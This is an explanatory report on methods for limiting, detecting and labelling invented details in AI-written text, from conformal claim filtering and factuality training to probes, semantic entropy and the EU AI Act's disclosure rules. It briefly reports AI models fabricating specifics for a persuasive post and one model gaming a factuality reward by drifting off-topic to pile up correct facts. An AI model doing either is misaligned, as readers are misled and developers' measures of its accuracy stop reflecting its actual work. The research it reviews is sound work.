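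The model first writes a text and splits it into claims. The system then scores each claim. In one of the better versions, the model writes five more texts from the same prompt, and a claim scores higher if it appears in more of them. Finally, the system deletes the low-scoring claims and joins the rest.

The cut-off comes from example texts in which people have already labelled each claim true or false. For each example, the developer finds the false claim with the highest score. A cut-off at that score would remove every false claim in the example. Suppose that nine example posts give these scores:

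0.12, 0.20, 0.29, 0.35, 0.43, 0.51, 0.62, 0.70, 0.88

With n examples and a permitted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here n is 9 and α is 20%, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.70, so the system deletes any claim that scores 0.70 or less.

If a tenth post comes from the same source as the examples, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten posts. In eight of those places, the claim scores 0.70 or less, so the system deletes it and every other false claim in the post. The edited post therefore has at least an 80% chance of containing nothing false.

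The guarantee assumes that the new post resembles the examples, which statisticians call exchangeability, so it doesn't cover angry posts if the cut-off was learned from biographies. The 80% is also an average, so posts about obscure fires could fail far more often than posts about famous ones. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew new sets of examples, the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Somebody also has to label the examples correctly, which is difficult in the first hours after a fire.

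The method was tested on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts of each of three kinds. For biographies, it raised the share of entirely correct texts from about 30% to 80%, but deleted roughly half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and deleted a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the gain was similar, and it deleted only a tenth of the claims.

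None of these prompts asked for persuasion, and the method might work poorly on prompts that do. The researchers treated subjective statements as acceptable, so "The managers should be ashamed" could stay in the ferry post after the claim about warnings was removed. Claims also score higher when they are consistent across drafts. Five more drafts would probably give five different numbers of warnings, which would show that 37 was a guess. But all five might blame the managers because the user asked for an angry post, and that accusation would score well without any evidence.

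Later researchers have tried to relax the assumptions. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2024 to hold within different groups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guarantee for each prompt. Its test set is closer to news because one of its eight subjects is events, but the texts are answers to questions.

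Deleting claims one at a time can also break a text. If the system removed the claim about the 37 warnings but kept "managers ignored them", "them" would have nothing to refer to. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that scoring claims independently suits biographies but fails in reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such cases by using a map of which claims depend on which, and keeping a claim only together with the claims that support it. A reliable map may not be available.

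How much text survives depends mainly on how well the system scores claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that a system can keep more claims if it judges them better or if the model makes fewer errors, and that retrieved documents can help. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single method removes hallucination, and they also favour combining methods in this way. For the ferry post, comparing each claim with the agency report would be a much better check than counting how often the claim appears in other drafts.

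### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Deleting a doubtful claim can remove true information along with the error. A model may assign low confidence to the claim that 14 people were hurt but high confidence to the claim that several were. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), the model writes a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim and assigns a confidence to each. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the cut-off, and deletes the claim if no version is.

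The table shows both methods applied to the ferry post, with made-up scores and a single cut-off of 0.70. In practice, a developer would have to set a separate cut-off for each method.

| Claim | Score | With deletion | With vaguer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a fire at the ferry terminal | 0.97 | kept | kept |
| It hurt 14 people | 0.58 | deleted | "It hurt several people" (0.90) |
| One was a nurse on a last shift | 0.24 | deleted | deleted |
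| Managers ignored 37 safety warnings | 0.41 | deleted | "There had been safety concerns" (0.74) |

The second row shows the benefit, and the last row shows a risk in persuasive text. The agency report doesn't mention safety concerns, but almost any terminal has had some, so the vaguer claim is likely to be true. Readers may still conclude from it that negligence caused the fire, so the method would have replaced a fabricated specific with something close to paltering.

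Goren and colleagues needed a way to measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps. They treat a claim as more informative when it fits fewer things:

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit) ÷ log(number of things of that kind)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" applies to fewer people, so it scores higher, at 0.39 compared with 0.28 for "born in England".

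One study compared making claims vaguer with deleting them, testing five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 other factual questions. Vaguer claims reduced the error rate, averaged over different amounts of retained information, by 21% more than deletion did for biographies and by 13% more for the other questions.

They also adapted the conformal method to choose a cut-off, but they limit the share of individual claims that are wrong, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto limit how many posts contain any false claim. A target of 5% would allow an average of 1.25 false claims in a 25-claim post. In tests, the error rate usually came close to the target. A cut-off set on the factual questions worked less well for biographies but still gave some control over the error rate.

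Readers may not want a vaguer text. Judging models compared 100 pairs of answers and rated the vaguer one more useful in 58, the original in 21 and neither in the rest. But for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, they rated the original more useful in 12 of 20 comparisons and the vaguer version in 3. In many of the comparisons that GPT-5.2's vaguer version lost, the original was about as accurate and gave more detail.

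Goren and colleagues also give examples of forecasts, moral questions, personal advice and imagined scenarios, but none of persuasive text, and they don't measure the results. At the strictest setting, several paragraphs about social media in 2035 shrank to "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology." A campaigner would be unlikely to publish anything so bland. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, adjusting how specific each claim is instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer.

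### Training a model to stay with the facts

All of these methods correct or constrain a model that still tends to guess. Developers can also train models not to guess, for example with the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose for short questions. Long text needs a different reward because it can be partly right.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning on models that reason at length before answering. Two well-known models of this kind had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than similar models without the reasoning. During training, a program split each answer into claims, searched the web for evidence and counted the supported ones. With F supported claims out of T, the reward is:

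F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy. On its own, it taught the model to give short answers, since stating one correct fact is easier than stating 50. The second part therefore rewards the number of supported claims. But a model could still earn both rewards by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one fact about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The third part discourages such digressions. The developer sets the weights λ and μ.

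The weights matter. For example, a short ferry post might make two claims, both supported, while a long one might make ten, six of them supported.

| | Accuracy part | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short post, 2 of 2 supported | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Long post, 6 of 10 supported | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Ignoring the judge, the higher weight on detail gives the long post the higher reward, even though four of its claims are unsupported. Deleting those four would raise its reward further, so the model is still rewarded for leaving them out.

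On six sets of factual prompts, the trained model's hallucination rate was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. A judging model preferred its answers more than half of the time. Factuality training usually makes answers shorter and less detailed, according to Chen and colleagues, so this result is better than usual. However, they used a similar claim-checking program for training and evaluation, so errors that the program tends to miss could affect both.

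*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes CURE, a method that combines training with deletion. CURE trains a model to list its claims and give each a confidence that matches how often such claims are right. The system can then leave out claims with low confidence. Like Chen and colleagues' method, CURE is designed for requests for information.

Such training might not carry over to the ferry post. A request for anger adds a second aim, and the judge in the third part of the reward could work against the first part if it rated the post with the nurse as more moving. Developers could test this by adding requests for emotive posts, and the news reports they concern, to the training prompts. The program would then check every claim against the report, and the judge would need the report too.

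## Detecting and labelling invented details

Once the ferry post is online, an editor, a platform or a reader may want to know which of its details are invented. Some detection methods need outside evidence about the fire. Others need access to a language model, to compare its repeated answers or examine its internal activity. The rest use only the text.

### Checking one claim at a time

Many checks against outside evidence follow a pattern set by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators then split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each one against English Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of its facts that Wikipedia supports.

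Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58%, the older InstructGPT 42%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71%. Developers have long since replaced these systems, but two patterns in their errors matter for news. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and all three systems were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning.

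Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but it may be less accurate for a single post, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in an average.

In 2024 a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with web search. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) and *ElementCheck* (2026) describe its steps, which would work like this for the ferry post:

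1. A model splits the post into separate facts.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, so "they ignored 37 of them" becomes "managers at the ferry terminal ignored 37 safety warnings".
3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the request.
4. It searches the web for each remaining fact and judges whether the results support it.

Critics of SAFE argue that its third step also discards some checkable claims. VeriScore, a rival system from the same year, extracts only checkable claims from the start, using the surrounding sentences as context.

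VeriScore is also designed to keep a text from scoring well by making very few claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the formula. A text's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. Its coverage is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of correct claims expected on that kind of subject, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set at 10, a post with two claims, both supported, scores 0.33, while one with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 0.60. This makes sense for an encyclopedia article, but an hour after a fire there may be only two facts to report, and the formula would still give the higher score to the post with four unsupported claims.

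Most of these systems search separately for every claim, so a post about one fire can trigger nearly the same search many times. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups related claims, keeps the evidence for reuse and searches only when it isn't confident of the answer. Skipping the search looks risky for news, since a model can be confident about an event that happened after its training data ended.

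*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the better evidence on the accuracy of search-based checking. The researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label their training data. To test this checker, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. Newer models may do better, but the test was fairly easy because every passage concerned a subject with a Wikipedia page.

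Checking also costs more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven leading models produce deliberately misleading news articles, then had a fact-checking agent with web search investigate them. An article cost an average of 1.5 US cents to write and 17.9 cents to check, about 12 times as much. For the cheapest model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. Searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

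The articles written without a source text tended to attach invented people to real institutions. In the ferry post, an equivalent would be a quotation from a made-up inspector at a real safety agency. A search would confirm that the agency exists, but a reporter might have to call the agency to find out that the inspector was invented.

### Checking numbers

A program can extract every number from a text and look for it in the source, which seems easier than checking a quotation or a causal claim. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, summarise 240 financial passages, and found that checking numbers has its own complications. They sorted unsupported quantities by how hard they are to detect, and the table shows the share of summaries in which their program found each kind.

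| Kind of quantity | Example | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on finance questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

Li and Liu warn that a strict check, which looks only for currency amounts, would miss the other two kinds of error. It would still have flagged most of the faulty summaries, because currency amounts were by far the most common error. In the ferry post, the equivalent of an implied quantity would be "a long history of ignored warnings", which contains no number for a program to extract.

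Their program also flagged details that the model had not invented. On real company reports that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, and Li and Liu attribute this to figures that the model had copied correctly. Most of the 17.9% in the last row were also faithful paraphrases.

Comparing summaries with one another gave the most useful clue. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the third model's summaries, whatever the passage was about. Similarly, Huang and colleagues noticed that each model reused a small set of expert-sounding names. Someone who reads one summary has no reason to question the figure, but a platform that handles thousands of texts could search for names and numbers that recur in unrelated stories. Li and Liu tested only one small model, which always picked its most probable next word, so other systems may repeat details less often.

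### Why fresh events defeat these checks

Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because their method assumes that the sources don't contradict one another and that nobody can reasonably dispute what they support. Neither assumption holds on the day of a disaster. On the afternoon after the Spanish train collision, a checker could have found a death toll of 69 or 74, depending on the page it opened.

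Missing evidence is a bigger problem than conflicting evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that they had labelled unsupported. They had given 23% of them that label after reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't include something that should have been there if it were true. A film missing from an actor's page is good evidence that the actor wasn't in it. But two hours after a fire, little has been published about it, so a survivor's true account and one from an invented nurse look equally unsupported.

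VeriScore and some other checkers sort claims into supported, contradicted and inconclusive, but *DeepFact* (2026) merges the last two into "unsupported" to compare these checkers with systems that give only two verdicts. The merged label hides a distinction that editors need for breaking news, because a contradicted claim should come out of the post, while an inconclusive one may need a phone call to check it.

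Searching too early makes true details look false. Waiting for more coverage doesn't always help, because later results may include copies of the ferry post that seem to support its invented details.

An editor can check within minutes whether a given report contains the detail. The agency report, for example, mentions no warnings. It therefore gave the writer no basis for the figure, though the figure could still be true.

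### Asking the model again

Someone who can put the same question to the model several times doesn't need any published evidence. If the model has no information about the number of warnings, it will probably give 37 once and other numbers later. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They took ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The simplest version of the measure is

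semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the result is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). High values suggest that the model is guessing.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, while a version that compared wording instead of meaning averaged 0.69.

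A post needs extra steps because a model may simply mention different things when it rewrites the post. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer, such as "How many safety warnings did managers ignore?" They collected three new answers to each question, added the original claim and averaged the entropy over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of lesser-known people, this method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

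The grouping step can make mistakes. In one of their examples, some answers gave an exact date and others only the year, and the method classified the model as uncertain although both kinds of answer were right. The same could happen with the hospital count. "Exactly 12" implies "at least 12", but not the other way round, so the method would put them in separate groups.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method also can't detect mistakes that a model makes every time. A widespread misconception will look reliable, and so will an accusation that the model repeats in every angry draft. A reader of the finished post usually doesn't know which model wrote it or what the user asked for.

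### Reading the model's activity

Ferrando and colleagues found internal activity in a model that indicated when a name was unfamiliar to it. Obeso and colleagues used this kind of activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They collected long answers to thousands of factual questions, using prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. The checker described above, Claude with web search, then labelled each detail as supported or not.

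They trained a probe on these labels. A probe is a small program that reads the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) and gives the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of that activity, and a stronger kind also makes small adjustments to the model itself. Each detail receives the highest score of any token in it, because only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the "02" in "born in 2002".

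The table gives ranking scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The last two tests use types of questions that were not in the probes' training data.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they had the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score rose too high, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used flagged details to trigger corrections. Together with further training,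 this reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B by 58%.

Probes of this kind detect invented entities, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. If the ferry operator and the safety agency are both real, "the agency warned the operator in March" may contain nothing for the probe to flag even if no warning was sent. Obeso and colleagues also didn't design their probes to detect source drift, such as a model writing "14" when the source it was given reads "at least 12".

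### Probes on unfamiliar text

The good results on medicine and mathematics suggest that a probe trained on encyclopedic answers might also work on news. In the same study, probes trained on one model's answers did nearly as well on other models' answers. Later tests are less encouraging.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on text increasingly unlike their training data. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On long texts, one of the best designs scored 0.32 when trained on examples from the same collection as the test, but 0.03 when trained on a mixture of other collections, some of which involved the same task. Obeso and colleagues' method scored 0.01 and −0.01 on two collections of news summaries.

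That comparison is harsh on Obeso and colleagues because it scores each summary as a whole, whereas their probes look for individual invented details. It also uses article summarisation, the source-drift task that they left out. The marking scheme mattered too. When a language model judged which answers were correct, the best design dropped from 0.33 to 0.14 on long texts, which is still a large drop.

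*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also reports that detectors built on individual neurons transfer poorly between six fields of knowledge. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a signal that scored 0.94 on prepared pairs of true and false answers scored only 0.48, about chance, on text the model had written itself.

Some high scores in this field may not measure detection. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 methods on six test collections and found that four of the collections put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a crude comparison of wording scored 0.98 without access to the model. A developer choosing a detector for news should therefore ask for results on news that a model wrote freely, and preferably on angry posts, which none of these studies tested.

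### A second model as the reader

Most probes use the internal activity of the model that wrote the text, so they don't work on commercial systems that keep this activity private. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) runs the source, the question and the finished answer through a different model. A probe then uses that model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer contains anything the source doesn't support. An editor could use this on a post from any chatbot, as long as the agency report was available.

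The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers from the RAGTruth collection and tested on 2,700 more. It reached ranking scores of 0.88 to 0.89 with four different reading models. Asking the same models whether the answer had unsupported content gave only 0.42 to 0.73. The best result, 0.92, came from combining the probe with a second detector that marks the suspicious words. The probe alone gives one score for the whole text and doesn't point to the 14. It was weakest on summaries, with scores of 0.77 to 0.84.

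Hussain and Kantarcioglu got a very different result on RAGTruth, where every method they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than chance. A likely reason is the small amount of training data, since they used 500 examples and kept a fifth of them for testing. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their probe memorises its training examples unless they limit its complexity, a problem that gets worse with less data. The two studies differ in other ways, including how far they compressed the models, so training data may not fully explain the different results.

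### Judging the text alone

A reader scrolling past the ferry post has neither the agency report nor access to the model. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect fake news without either. They generated 6,798 fake news articles, from wholly false stories to true ones with small distortions, and asked a range of models to classify each as real or fake. The table shows the share that three of the models recognised as fake in the half of the collection that went through successive rounds of revision.

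| Model | Story built on a false claim | True claim, details slightly altered | True claim, context from another story | True claim, invented context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 66% | 66% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 52% | 47% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The ferry post belongs in the last column because it adds an invented nurse and invented warnings to a real fire. The newer models did far better than GPT-4o in that column but still missed between a fifth and nearly half of the articles. Invented experts and citations made an article easier to catch, while added true facts made it harder. GPT-5.1 also did comparatively badly on local news, which would include a small fire.

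Every article in the collection is fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the models would call a genuine article fake, so part of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models could come from a difference in how readily they answer "fake".

How authoritative an article sounds is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Huang and colleagues had a model rate, from the text alone, how credible each article's sources looked. Higher-rated articles named more real people and organisations, but the fact-checking agent was hardly more likely to find support for their claims.

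### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, which is better than the probes and the search-based checker managed on long text. How far anyone can trust its flags depends on how common false claims are. Here are the results for 1,000 claims:

| | 200 false claims (20%) | 20 false claims (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| false claims flagged | 180 | 18 |
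| true claims flagged | 80 | 98 |
| share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |

Both columns use the same detector. When false claims are rare, it flags more true claims than false ones because there are so many more true claims. If 2% of claims are false, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of true claims for half of its flags to be right.

A detector's score can fall when the models it checks make fewer mistakes, and Rathmayr and colleagues observed this effect in their own tests. They used F1, which combines the share of faulty answers caught with the share of flags that are right. Their best probe scored 0.76 on the whole collection, in which 35% of answers were faulty, but only 0.40 on the two models that made mistakes in about 10% of answers.

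A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful, depending on how it is used. In the right-hand column, an editor who checked all 116 flagged claims would find 18 of the 20 false ones and could skip the other 884. A platform that put a public warning on each flagged claim would wrongly warn readers about 98 accurate ones. The share of false claims also varies with the text. It may be close to the right-hand column's share in a post that restates an agency report, and higher than the left-hand column's in one that a model wrote from a single line of instructions.

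### Crowd notes, chatbots and AI labels

On X, volunteers can attach a Community Note to a misleading post. The platform shows the note publicly only after users who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This guards against partisan notes but takes time, because somebody has to notice the claim, find evidence against it and write the note, and then enough others have to rate it. A post about a fire may get most of its readers before a note appears. Volunteers, like professional fact-checkers, will also find an invented statistic harder to disprove than a faked photograph.

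Asking a chatbot is quicker, but a chatbot without a search tool has to do the task that GPT-5.1 often failed, and one with search depends on what people have published about the fire. Its reply can also add new errors, as when Grok correctly rejected a rumour about Zohran Mamdani but then attributed a false quotation to him.

Disclosure laws instead require organisations to tell readers where a text came from. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system to generate or alter text must disclose that the text is artificial if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires companies that provide such systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

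The duty to disclose has an exception that covers much of journalism. No disclosure is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could run an AI-written column about the ferry fire without a label after an editor had approved it. Whether the 37 warnings stayed in the column would depend on whether the editor asked where they came from. The duty also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the person who wanted an angry post may be one of them.

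Even where a label appears, it does not show whether a figure is true. To judge the number of warnings, a reader needs to know who counted them. A chatbot's accurate summary of the agency report would be labelled, while a column in which a human writer invented the 37 warnings would not. A reader who treats the label as a warning will doubt the correct "at least 12" as much as the invented 14, and may trust unlabelled text too much. Programs that detect AI writing, such as Pangram, have the same limitation, because they estimate only whether a person or an AI wrote the text.
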